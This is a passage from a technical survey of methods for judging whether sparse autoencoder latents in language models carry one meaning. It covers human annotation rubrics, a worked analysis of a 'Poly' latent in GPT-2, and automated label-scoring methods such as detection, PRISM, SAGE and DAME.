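Bricken and colleagues wanted a measure that covered weak firings as well as strong ones, so they wrote a rubric for human annotators. The annotator reads the promoted tokens and examples from all the activation intervals, and forms an interpretation. The annotator then rates:

- confidence in the interpretation, from 0 to 3
- how well the tokens with high activations fit it, from 0 to 5
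- how well the promoted output tokens fit it, from 0 to 3
- whether any output tokens that don't fit have clearly smaller effects than those that do, 0 or 1
- how specific the interpretation is, from 0 to 3

The maximum is 14, because the fourth item does not apply if all the output tokens fit.

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored each interval separately against his overall interpretation of the unit. The median score was 12 for intervals from latents and 0 for those from neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Stronger intervals fitted their interpretations better than weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent's direction may be at a slight angle to the concept it should represent, which would show up mainly in weak firings.

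They also trained an SAE on a network whose weights they had shuffled at random. Some of its latents scored zero. Others scored well above zero, but lower than the trained network's latents. Many of the shuffled network's latents fire on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", which makes them easy to describe. An interpretable latent is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything interesting.

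A high score does not rule out a second meaning. If a latent fires on both plural nouns and Arabic script, an annotator who names both might take off points only for specificity. Different results can also produce the same total. A score of 8 could come from a confident interpretation that fits the text perfectly but is completely unspecific and has no connection to the output, or from middling scores on everything. Only one person did the scoring, so the results don't show how much annotators would disagree. In the BERT study, the most generous of six annotators reported almost three times as many patterns per direction as the strictest.

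### A procedure for annotating one latent

The following steps are assembled from published practice rather than taken from a single study.

1. **Collect passages.** Sample firings from about ten activation ranges and from at least two kinds of text, including one unlike the SAE's training data. Note how many firings each range contains. Mix in some random passages as a control, and hide the text after each firing for a first reading.
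2. **Group before naming.** Sort the passages by what they seem to have in common, without looking at any automatic label. Keep the misfits in a separate pile instead of stretching a group to include them.
3. **Label each group.** Make the label as narrow as the passages allow, and state whether it refers to a token, a word sense, a grammatical role or a topic.
4. **Compare the output tokens.** Check whether the promoted tokens would make sense as continuations for every group.
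5. **Test new text.** For each label, write passages that fit it and near misses that differ in one respect. Include fitting passages in unusual settings, to catch absorption.
6. **Choose a verdict** from the table below, and record a confidence level along with the passages that don't fit.
7. **Repeat with a second annotator** who has not seen the first one's groups, labels or verdict.

| Verdict | When to use it |
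|---|---|
| One concept | One label predicts nearly all firings, weak ones included, and passes the tests |
| One concept with exceptions | One label predicts most firings, and the annotator can list the cases it gets wrong |
| Related family | There are several groups, and a broader label also predicts the new text |
| Unrelated concepts | At least two groups pass their own tests, and no broader label does |
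| Uninterpretable | The passages form no clearer groups than the random control does |

The hardest choice is whether to label a latent as a family of related concepts or as several unrelated ones, because a determined annotator can find a phrase that covers almost anything. Testing the phrase on new text helps. If Bloom's latent for thanks and apologies represents acknowledging what one person has done to another, it should also fire on "I forgive you" and "I owe you one". If it fires on neither, that label is too broad, and the annotator should keep the two narrow ones.

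The number of passages an annotator reads limits which meanings they can find. If a second meaning accounts for 10% of firings, a random sample of 29 firings has a 95% chance of including at least one example of it. But a single odd passage looks like noise, and Bolukbasi and colleagues required at least three examples before they counted a pattern. A sample needs 61 firings to have a 95% chance of including at least three. An annotator who reads only the top 20 examples could easily miss the second meaning, even if those examples were a random sample.

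When comparing two annotators, raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose that each calls 80 of 100 latents monosemantic, and that they give the same verdict on 80. If they had assigned their verdicts at random, they would still have agreed on $0.8\times 0.8 + 0.2\times 0.2 = 68\%$. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, measures how much of the remaining gap they closed:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80-0.68}{1-0.68} = 0.375$$

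This is modest agreement, although 80% sounds high.

### Trying it on the "Poly" latent

Latent 8854 in Bloom's layer-4 SAE for GPT-2 small has two automatic labels on Neuronpedia. The GPT-3.5-turbo label describes it as responding to words related to "Poly", possibly a proper noun or a technical term. The GPT-4o-mini label also mentions "Poly" but adds that it probably indicates educational institutions or organisations. A reader with only the first label would be more likely to expect the latent to respond to a passage on polyester.

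The latent fires on 0.008% of tokens. The dashboard draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, so if the percentage comes from the same text, there are about 250 firings. One person could read them all. The final verdict depends on that reading, but the annotator can first use the other information on the page to guess which groups to look for.

The ten most promoted tokens are "gon", "morph", "nesia", "graph", "phony", "nom", "meric", "ester", "Poly" and "culus". The first eight continue words that start with "poly", as in polygon, polymorph, Polynesia, polygraph, polyphony, polynomial, polymeric and polyester. These words share no topic, and none refers to a school. "Poly" itself may be on the list because of the input, since GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens.

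The suppressed tokens include "Eisenhower" and "oldemort", which score around −0.7 despite having no apparent connection to the latent, so the score of 0.91 for "culus" may not mean much either. The eight endings are more convincing because they share a pattern.

They also suggest why the labels disagree. When GPT-2 processes "Poly", it has no access to the next token, which could be "nesia" or "ester", and only the earlier text can indicate which is coming. An annotator who reads the whole passage sees Pacific islands in one example and shirts in another, and may take the latent for a mixture of topics. If several of the strongest examples concern a college such as Cal Poly, the theme may look like education. An annotator who hides the rest of each passage will see the same fragment every time.

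That leaves three candidate labels, which make different predictions:

| Test text | The fragment "Poly" | A word that "Poly" has begun | Educational institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the islands of Polynesia" | fires | fires | silent |
| "a student at Cal Poly" | fires | weak or silent | fires |
| "a student at Caltech" | silent | silent | fires |

Testing near misses such as "monopoly", "Polly" and "polite" would show how much the exact letters matter. The annotator has to check how GPT-2's tokenizer splits each word, because the fragment is not a separate token in a word that is encoded as a single token. Capital letters also change the token, so "Polyester" and "polyester" need separate tests.

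On this evidence, the latent provisionally counts as one concept, labeled "the fragment 'Poly', usually at the start of a longer word". This verdict has low confidence until somebody has sorted the 250 passages and run the tests. Promoted tokens describe the latent's effect on the output, and it could still fire weakly on something unrelated. As with the "keys" latent, an annotator interested in topics rather than word forms might reach a different verdict.

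Similar latents in nearby layers show how little the agreement or disagreement of automatic labels proves.

| Layer and latent | GPT-3.5-turbo's label | GPT-4o-mini's label | Most promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1784 | words related to polymers | polymers | gon, ester, phony, meric |
| 4, 8854 | words related to "Poly" | "Poly", perhaps institutions | gon, morph, nesia, graph |
| 5, 11785 | compounds starting with "Poly" | polyunsaturated fats | gon, ester, secut, meric |
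| 6, 7911 | the name "Molyneux" | the word "poly" | sis, tics, tes, tic |

The layer-5 latent shares seven of its ten most promoted tokens with the layer-4 latent, including "nesia", "graph" and "phony". Yet both of its labels are about chemistry, so a reader would expect it not to activate on "Polynesia". The labels may agree because both models labeled the latent from similar top examples, and a second label based on the same biased sample adds little information.

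At layer 6, the top four promoted tokens complete "analysis", "analytics", "analytes" and "analytic". Neither label mentions analysis. Two other promoted tokens, "gon" and "mers", fit "polygon" and "polymers". The latent may respond to unfinished words in which "ly" has just appeared, such as "analy", "poly" and "Moly", which would explain the whole list. An annotator who grouped passages by topic could easily report three unrelated concepts. Latent 15,883 at layer 8 poses the same difficulty. Neuronpedia gives it one label about "Poll" in different contexts and another that connects "poll" with pollution.

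### One label for many latents

The first three latents in that table seem to do similar things but have different labels. Annotators also give the same label to latents that behave differently, which McCann (2026) calls descriptive collision in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. The problem lies in the labels, so it can affect even perfectly monosemantic latents.

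McCann examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, a much smaller language model. Marks and colleagues had labelled them by hand for their work on sparse feature circuits, which traces how latents combine to produce a model's behaviour. There were only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of latents shared theirs with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", appeared 101 times, across 18 combinations of layer and model component. (McCann's source counts, 470 and 277 with one duplicate, would give 746 latents instead of 722.)

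To measure the loss of information, McCann asks how well a label identifies a latent. If $N$ is the number of latents and $n_a$ is the number with label $a$, the information in the label, in bits, is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Singling out one of four latents takes 2 bits. If two are labelled "plural nouns" and the others "dates" and "Arabic script", the label provides 1.5 bits on average, because half of the time it leaves a choice between two latents. Singling out one of the 722 latents takes 9.5 bits, and the labels provide 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven latents.

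The annotators often knew more than their labels convey. They added notes to 70 latents, and 39 of those notes contain hedges such as "mostly", "mainly" or "except". Notes on various "plural nouns" latents restrict them to algebra, to scientific text or to nouns that are the object of a preposition. Under the procedure above, many of these latents would count as one concept with exceptions, but in a table that keeps only the label, they all look clean and identical. The hedging rate applies only to latents with notes, though, and annotators probably wrote notes mainly when something was odd.

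The collision rate probably overstates the problem for a typical dictionary. Almost all of the fifteen most common labels concern grammatical number or gender, so the collection covers a narrow range of concepts in great detail. Some repetition may also be harmless, since a model that represents plural nouns at one layer may well do so at the next. McCann acknowledges this possibility but has not separated harmless collisions from harmful ones.

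In another way, the collision rate is too low, because it counts only identical labels. "Plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) do not count as a collision. None of the labels on the "Poly" latents at layers 2, 4 and 5 collide either, although a reader would struggle to tell those latents apart. McCann expects automatic labels to collide at least as often as human ones but did not test this. If language models vary their wording more than people do, exact matching could miss most of their collisions.

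McCann proposes two corrections to detection scoring, in which a judge uses a label to predict which passages activate the latent. The easier one divides the score by the number of latents that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009. This flags shared labels but has odd consequences. Annotating another layer could lower a label's score even if the label is as accurate as before, and adding a different meaningless word to each label would remove the penalty.

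The other correction, discrimination scoring, tests whether a label can distinguish a latent from its closest neighbours. The researcher finds the $k$ latents that most often fire on the same tokens as latent $f$. For each neighbour $g$, the researcher collects pairs of passages, one on which only $f$ fires and one on which only $g$ fires. The judge sees the label for $f$ and estimates how likely $f$ is to fire on each passage. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher estimate to the passage on which $f$ fires.

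Suppose $f$ fires on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in recipes. The label "plural nouns" fits both passages in every pair, so the judge can only guess, and the score will be about 0.5. The label "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that this takes about 32 times as much compute as an ordinary detection score.

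McCann describes the method but did not run it. It could also help expose polysemanticity. If $f$ has a second meaning that the label omits, some of the passages on which only $f$ fires will show that meaning, and the judge will tend to get those pairs wrong. A low score can therefore come from either a label that is too broad or one that is incomplete, and an annotator would have to read the failed pairs to tell which.

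### Ratings from a crowd

Careful annotation takes time, so researchers have also paid many online workers to judge labels. Most of these studies show workers the top-activating examples and ask whether the label fits. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of the activating examples that the label covers, so a label as broad as "text" would get a perfect score. It doesn't test whether the unit also fires on everything else that fits the label, or whether the label holds for weaker activations.

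The final version of that work, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), instead estimates the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across a whole dataset. It studies neurons in image models, but the same two obstacles, rare concepts and workers' mistakes, would arise for GPT-2 latents.

Labelling all 50,000 images for one neuron and one label would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheaper but often useless. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing no example at all. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use SigLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, to guess where the concept appears. They then choose images mostly in proportion to

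$$|\bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i|$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\bar{c}_i$ is SigLIP's guess, both measured relative to their averages. One fifth of the sampling probability stays uniform, so that every image has a chance of selection. To keep the estimate fair, an image that was 50 times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counts for only one fiftieth as much. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

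The correction for mistakes is just as important when concepts are rare. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. Suppose that a concept is present in 5% of images and three workers look at one of them. If two say yes and one says no, a majority vote marks the concept as present. Bayes' rule gives a different answer:

$$\frac{0.05\times 0.77^2\times 0.23}{0.05\times 0.77^2\times 0.23+0.95\times 0.23^2\times 0.77}=0.15$$

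The concept is probably absent, because far more images lack it than contain it, so mistaken votes in favour outnumber correct ones. Even three votes in favour raise the probability that it is present to only 66%. Oikarinen and colleagues use this probability instead of a yes-or-no answer, and can replace the 5% starting probability with SigLIP's estimate for the particular image. This cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three. Together, the two methods reduced the cost about 40-fold, to $2.16 per neuron-label pair.

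They then compared five labelling methods on 200 neurons, with 180 images per neuron and three workers per image. The best method, which was the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations, had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Two newer methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they worked from top examples and wrote labels that were too specific, as "polyunsaturated fats" is for a "Poly" latent.

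SAE latents may do better, since they tend to be more specific than neurons. Bricken and colleagues compared latents with computed tests for their concepts and found correlations of 0.74 for Arabic script and 0.80 for DNA, though they had picked latents whose concepts were easy to define. Their main base64 latent reached only 0.38, mostly because the test also accepted strings, such as hexadecimal numbers, that activate a different latent. So a low correlation can mean that the latent is mixed, the label is poor, or the raters are applying the label more broadly than the annotator intended.

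To use this method on GPT-2, a researcher could replace SigLIP with a language model that guesses which passages fit the label. Without such a model, choosing inputs by activation alone still works much better than choosing them at random, according to the 2025 version. Crowd workers have limited expertise and may favour simple labels over accurate technical ones. Few would notice, for instance, that a string of base64 encodes readable text.

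## Labels written and tested by language models

One person spending five minutes per latent would need about a year of full-time work to annotate just one of Bloom's twelve SAEs, so language models do most of the labelling. In the usual pipeline, a model called the explainer reads passages where the latent fires and writes a short label. A second model, the judge, is given the label but not the activations, and predicts where the latent will fire. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score.

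The score measures how well the label performs, and a latent with two meanings can get a high score in several ways, so a high score does not show that the latent is monosemantic.

### Simulation and detection

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, established the method that later work followed, using the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 read five 64-token passages with the neuron's activations, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and wrote an explanation. Using only that explanation, it then predicted the activation for every token in new passages on the same scale. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI's summary reports scores of at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons. The summary lists polysemanticity among the possible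 reasons why short explanations fail.

An explanation can score 0.8 and still miss a second meaning. If a neuron fires rarely and always at the same strength, and the explanation covers a share $s$ of its firings without predicting any false ones, the correlation is about $\sqrt{s}$. An explanation that misses half the firings therefore scores 0.71, and one that misses 36% scores 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations that had scored best. Only 64% of the text that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and the explanations covered half of the text that activated it.

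Simulation is also expensive, because the judge must produce a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that this effort is mostly wasted on SAEs, because a latent is inactive on almost all tokens and the main thing to predict is whether it fires at all. In their alternative, detection scoring, the judge reads whole passages and predicts whether the latent fires in each. The test set contains 100 passages where the latent fires, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 random passages where it does not. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 latents cost about \$600, compared with \$18,700 for token-by-token simulation.

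They also introduced fuzzing, in which the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right place. Fuzzing and detection can give the same label very different scores. One label for a latent in Gemma 2 9B describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge could recognise a marked "is" as such a verb, but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than chance, because nearly every passage contains such a verb. Of the three methods, fuzzing gave scores that correlated best with human ratings of the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

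### How a second meaning escapes

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. The explainer is shown only the Socrates examples and writes the label "mentions of Socrates". If the test passages are a random sample of text, they probably mention neither. In 100 random passages of 32 tokens, the expected number of firings is 0.32, and 73% of such samples contain none. When there are none, the judge correctly answers "does not fire" for every passage, and the label gets a perfect score. Almost any other label for something rare would score equally well.

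Zhang and Wang present this as a problem with detection scoring, but it applies only if all the test passages are random. In the test that Paulo and colleagues use, the latent fires on half of the passages. If the two triggers are equally common, the Socrates label scores 75% on that test, by the same arithmetic as for the neuron descriptions of Tigges and colleagues.

A score of 75% should raise suspicion, but it is ordinary. In one of Paulo and colleagues' main tests, the median detection score was 0.74, and randomly assigned labels scored 0.51. A label that misses half of what its latent does therefore looks typical, and a rarer second meaning would be even harder to notice.

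In one real example, the explainer was given only a latent's top-activating passages, and its label described buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. That label scored 0.74 on detection. When the explainer was given passages from the whole range of activations, its label also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, had already reported in July 2024 that labels written from the top examples of GPT-2's latents tended to be too narrow to describe weaker activations.

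The better label still doesn't show how many meanings the latent has. Neither label mentions spelling, but "Buffer", "buff" and "Buffy" all begin with the same four letters, so this may be another latent like the "Poly" one, whose single concept is a word fragment.

Zhang and Wang point out that automated scores measure whether a latent's behaviour can be described. A judge who reads the label "Socrates or Los Angeles" can predict perfectly when the latent fires, so the latent scores as well as one that fires on Socrates alone. However, the explainer may not be allowed to write such a label. Paulo and colleagues prompt it to be brief and forbid "lists of possible interpretations", which pushes it to pick one meaning or find a phrase vague enough to cover both.

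Showing the explainer more varied passages can also produce that kind of vagueness. One latent fires on descriptions of food, often leftovers. A label based on top passages identified this and scored 0.89 on detection. When the explainer read a sample from the whole range, it wrote a label about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54. Neither way of sampling is reliable by itself, so it seems sensible to try both and keep the label that scores better on passages from the whole range.

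A label can also be too broad and still score well. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" fits every firing, and random passages rarely contain the word, so the judge will rarely make a mistake. Harder test passages, such as ones where "stop" follows other words, would expose the fault. EleutherAI tried taking harder passages from latents with similar decoder directions, but its method did not properly account for latents that fire together, and it put the results in an appendix. McCann later proposed a similar approach using latents that fire on the same tokens.

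### PRISM: five labels for each unit

If one label is too few, the explainer can write several. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that always produces five, for neurons or latents:

1. **Sample by percentile.** Run web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens and average the unit's activation over each excerpt. Take 1,000 excerpts at even steps through the top 1%.
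2. **Embed.** Use a second model to turn each excerpt into a vector, so that texts with similar content lie close together.
3. **Cluster.** Sort the vectors into five groups with k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearest of five centres.
4. **Label.** Give Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens in brackets, and ask for a short description.
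5. **Compare.** Embed the five labels and average the cosine similarity over all ten pairs. A low average counts as evidence of polysemanticity.

Suppose labels with the same meaning have a similarity of 0.9 and unrelated labels have a similarity of 0.3. If four of the five labels share a meaning and the fifth is unrelated, the average similarity is $(6\times 0.9+4\times 0.3)/10 = 0.66$. If three share one meaning and two share another, it is 0.54. Cluster size doesn't affect the average, so a cluster of 20 excerpts with an unrelated label lowers it as much as a cluster of 200 would.

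The method always finds five clusters, however many meanings a unit has. If a unit has one meaning, the labels should be nearly the same and their average similarity should be high. That probably works for a unit that responds to a topic. It could fail for the "Poly" latent, because the clustering compares whole excerpts, and texts about Polynesia, polyester and Cal Poly have little in common. Gemini is also prompted to look for overarching concepts and not to quote words from the text, which makes the problem worse. A latent for one word fragment could easily receive several unrelated topics as labels. If a unit has eight meanings, some of them have to share a cluster.

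Very rare latents cause a different problem. If a latent fires on fewer than about one token in 50,000, more than 99% of the excerpts contain no firing. Some of the 1,000 "high-activation" excerpts will then contain no firing either, but they still go through clustering and labelling like the rest.

To test the labels, Gemini writes ten texts for each label, and the researchers compare the unit's average activation on these texts with its activation on 1,000 unrelated texts. The AUC is the probability that a text written for the label activates the unit more than an unrelated text does, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The tests cover about 60 units per model, from three layers.

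| Units | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of the five | Rival method's single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

For GPT-2 XL, the best of five PRISM labels scored 0.85, against 0.64 for the single label from Bills and colleagues. PRISM's average label did no better than the older one. Extra attempts raise the score even when the labels are wrong, since the best of five descriptions taken from other neurons still reached 0.65. The fairer comparison is therefore 0.85 against 0.65, and by that standard PRISM usually finds at least one thing that a neuron responds to.

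The other four labels are much weaker, averaging 0.60 if the best averages 0.85 and all five average 0.65. This is a problem for the polysemanticity score, which weights all five equally, since two labels can differ because the neuron has two meanings or because one label is wrong.

The GPT-2 small latents come from OpenAI's TopK family, and the labels PRISM is compared with come from a method that also uses a unit's effect on the model's output. PRISM's best label only ties with that method's, and PRISM's average label scores close to chance. The paper takes its results across four models as a sign that neurons are easier to interpret reliably than latents.

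Another possible reason is that a latent does not fire on most texts. AUC usually counts a pair of texts on which the latent does not fire as a tie, worth half a point, which pulls the result toward 0.5. If a latent never fires on unrelated text, an AUC of 0.57 means that it fires on 14% of the texts written for its label. This is still a poor result, and it could mean that the labels are wrong, or that they give the right topic but Gemini's texts lack the exact trigger. Either way, similarity between these labels is weak evidence about how many meanings GPT-2 small's latents have.

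One of the paper's co-authors checked PRISM's scores by labelling the clusters for six units and rating how coherent the labels were, without seeing Gemini's descriptions. The ratings correlated highly with its scores. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, the co-author and Gemini both mentioned special occasions and US presidents, but the co-author also wrote "separation" and "encryption" where Gemini wrote about recollection and personal experiences. Six cases and one rater are too few to establish much. The rater also worked from clusters PRISM had already made, so the check could not show whether five was the right number of clusters.

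### SAGE: testing labels by experiment

PRISM does not use the test results to improve its labels. NeuronScope does, and Liu and colleagues report that its refined descriptions predict activations better than single-pass explanations do. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a similar loop for SAE latents, in which a language model writes new sentences to test its own guesses.

GPT-5 first reads the ten top-activating passages from Neuronpedia and proposes four hypotheses about the latent. For each hypothesis, it writes a sentence that should activate the latent, and the system runs the sentence through the model being studied and records the activation. GPT-5 can then accept the hypothesis, reject it, reword it, or keep it and try a different sentence. After several rounds, it writes a final label from the hypotheses it accepted. If it accepted two that don't overlap, the label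 can include both.

Testing often shows that a label is too broad. Neuronpedia describes one unit in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B as detecting negative contractions that end in "n't". The unit stayed silent on "won't" and "don't", and SAGE narrowed the label to "can't". (The Qwen units come from a transcoder, a close relative of an SAE that predicts an MLP block's output from its input.)

Another Qwen unit is more like the Socrates and Los Angeles example. According to SAGE, it fires on "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". It does not fire on "hamster" or "Amsterdam", which rules out a label based on the spelling all four share, an "m" shortly before "st". A list of activating passages would not have shown this, because neither word would be on it.

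Han and colleagues tested ten latents from each of four layers in three models, none of them GPT-2. To measure generative accuracy, they had a model write sentences from the label alone and calculated the fraction that raised the latent above half of its highest activation in the original ten passages. At layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B, generative accuracy was 0.30 with Neuronpedia-style labels and 0.80 with SAGE labels. At layer 23 of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it was 0.12 and 0.67. The correlation between simulated and real activations improved less at these two layers, from 0.65 to 0.70 and from 0.52 to 0.68 respectively, and it did not improve at layer 11 of Qwen3-4B.

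Generative accuracy is poor at detecting meanings that a label misses. The label "mentions of Socrates" would get a perfect score because every sentence about Socrates activates the latent, and nobody working from that label would write a sentence about Los Angeles, which also activates it. EleutherAI pointed out this weakness in 2024. Simulation lowers the score when a label omits some of the firings, and SAGE's gains are smaller on this measure.

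SAGE can also miss a rare or weak second meaning because it starts from the top ten passages, which may contain no example of it. GPT-5 could still find that meaning while writing test sentences, but only by chance. Starting from passages across the whole range of activations would be an easy improvement.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains the explainer itself. A model wrote several labels for a latent, another model wrote texts from each label, and the explainer was trained to prefer labels whose texts activated the latent most strongly. Across the layers tested in three models, its generative accuracy was 27–58%, compared with 16–38% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 19–54% for labels that GPT-5 wrote for the site. Because the training signal for a label is the single highest activation among its texts, this training should make labels more accurate about one meaning,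 but it gives the explainer no incentive to describe anything beyond the strongest trigger.

### DAME: ranking passages and weighting latents

Zhang and Wang's own method, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), changes both the question the judge answers and the choice of latents. Most studies sample latents uniformly, although some latents matter far more to the reconstruction than others. Each SAE they examined has thousands of latents, but the ten that fire most often account for a median of 7.8% of all activation.

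They define the dominance of latent $i$ on input $x$ as its share of the total activation there:

$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

If three latents are active at 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. DAME averages each latent's dominance over many tokens, sorts the latents by that average and divides them into quarters. It then samples 20 latents from each quarter, leaving out any that fire in fewer than 80 of the collected passages.

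Mistral-7B, a fairly small language model, labels each latent in at most 15 words, using the 20 passages that activate it most strongly but not the activation values. The same model then tests the label by answering 20 questions. In each, it uses only the label to rank three passages by how strongly they activate the latent. One passage comes from the strongest that remain, one from the group just below them and one from the weakest. An answer counts only if the whole order is right, so guessing would succeed one time in six.

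The latent for Socrates and Los Angeles shows how leaving a meaning out of a label affects the test score. Suppose that the two triggers are equally common and equally strong, and that the weakest passage contains neither. If the label names both, the judge can put the weakest passage last but has to guess the order of the other two, so the score is 50%. If the label names only Socrates, the score drops to 29%, because the strongest passage is sometimes about Los Angeles and looks irrelevant. Under detection, the same omission lowers the score from 100% to 75%, a smaller relative drop.

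DAME cannot count a feature's meanings, because a label that names two triggers fits easily within the 15-word limit. Zhang and Wang accept that their score is only indirect evidence of monosemanticity.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average and the rest scored 64.1%. The dominant quarter scored lower in 65.2% of the SAEs. The difference is highly statistically significant but small. It amounts to less than half a question out of the 20 asked per latent, and the standardised effect size is 0.28.

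It would also be very hard to see in a single SAE. Twenty dominant latents with 20 questions each give 400 answers, and chance alone typically moves a percentage based on 400 answers by about 2.4 points. Noise this large could explain some of the SAEs that go against the trend. A researcher who runs DAME once on one SAE will therefore learn little about whether that SAE has the problem.

The average hides large differences between types of SAE.

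| Type of SAE | How it limits activity | Median number of active latents | Dominant quarter minus the rest, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | keeps a fixed number across a batch of tokens | 49 | −5.9 |
| TopK | keeps a fixed number at each token | 100 | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | like BatchTopK, with nested dictionaries | 50 | −4.0 |
| P-anneal | sparsity penalty that changes during training | 292 | −3.2 |
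| Standard ReLU | L1 penalty | 354 | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | learned threshold for each latent | 691 | +1.1 |
| Gated | separate step decides whether a latent fires | more than the model's width | +1.7 |

The results for JumpReLU and Gated SAEs are not significantly different from zero. Zhang and Wang suspect that the SAEs' training settings are responsible. So many latents are active at once in these SAEs that none contributes a large share, so being the dominant latent means little. In the table, the deficit is largest in the three SAE types with the fewest active latents, which fits this explanation.

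They also trained 105 SAEs on artificial data with 128 known concepts, where they could control the sparsity and did not need a judge. In 71 of these SAEs, the dominant latents were significantly less specific to one concept. All 15 JumpReLU SAEs showed this deficit, so the settings probably do explain that exception. Only three of the 15 Gated SAEs did, so the Gated design itself might avoid the problem.

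The figure for standard ReLU SAEs should be treated with some caution because it includes 96 SAEs for GPT-2 small that appear to be converted versions of OpenAI's TopK SAEs, although Zhang and Wang list them as standard ReLU. The 32,768-latent versions should have 32 latents active per token, but the GPT-2 group as a whole averaged 605. That group probably includes other SAEs too, but if the study ran the converted ones without the TopK step, far too many of their latents would have been active, which would have weakened any effect of dominance.

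Dominant latents still scored lower when Zhang and Wang compared latents that fire about equally often, so frequency alone does not seem to explain the deficit, although the very frequent, mostly uninterpretable latents that Bloom reports would probably rank high on dominance. The deficit also persisted with longer labels and, on six SAEs, when GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model, served as explainer or judge. Mistral's limitations therefore do not seem to be the cause.

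Zhang and Wang measured each latent's share of the SAE's activation, though they describe dominant latents as those "contributing most to model computation". A latent can be very active without having much effect on the model's predictions. To show that the latents that matter most are the least monosemantic, someone would have to rank them by their effect on those predictions.

### Feature sharding

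Zhang and Wang also found that dominant latents are more redundant. In the median SAE, latents in the dominant quarter have 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent, where two latents count as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Some of these pairs show what they call feature sharding, in which latents with nearly the same decoder direction fire in different contexts. They give the example of a model that represents colour along one direction. An SAE might learn one latent that adds this direction when the text is also about women, and others that add it in different grammatical positions. Since only one of these latents fires at a time, the SAE stays sparse and reconstructs the activations well. But a researcher who traces a prediction back to one of these latents finds colour combined with an irrelevant condition, and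 may mistake the condition for part of the concept.

Sharding is almost the reverse of polysemanticity, since it spreads one concept over several latents. The label tests in this section are not designed to find it. Each shard can have a clean, accurate label that scores well, but the label doesn't show that another latent writes much the same thing. Sharding is also the opposite of descriptive collision, because similar latents have different labels.

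The detailed example comes from a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M. Latent 41902 fires on "the", and latent 46571 fires on possessives such as "whose". In the sample, they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only seven of those times were together. The cosine similarity is 0.21 between their encoder directions and 0.74 between their decoder directions. Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither latent was naturally active. The additions raised the score of "aim" as the next token by an average of 0.56 and 0.61, and their overall effects on the output had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

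The similar effects are better evidence of sharding than the directions are. A cosine of 0.74 leaves about 45% of each direction's squared length unshared. Definite articles and possessives have similar grammatical roles, so the model could represent them as two related concepts with overlapping directions, as in the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained. In that case, separate SAE latents would be correct.

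Among many pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fire in largely separate places, as sharding predicts. In another 15.3%, one latent fires mostly where the other also fires. Absorption could produce this pattern, but so could a broad latent and a narrower one that happen to fire together.

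## Measuring polysemanticity without a written label

A label can score badly because the latent is mixed or because the explainer described a clean latent poorly. PRISM's similarity score and DAME cannot separate these cases, because both start from labels that a language model wrote. Other measures leave out the label and compare the inputs that activate a latent. But these measures define a single meaning differently, so a latent can look clean on one measure and mixed on another.

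### Similarity in an outside embedding

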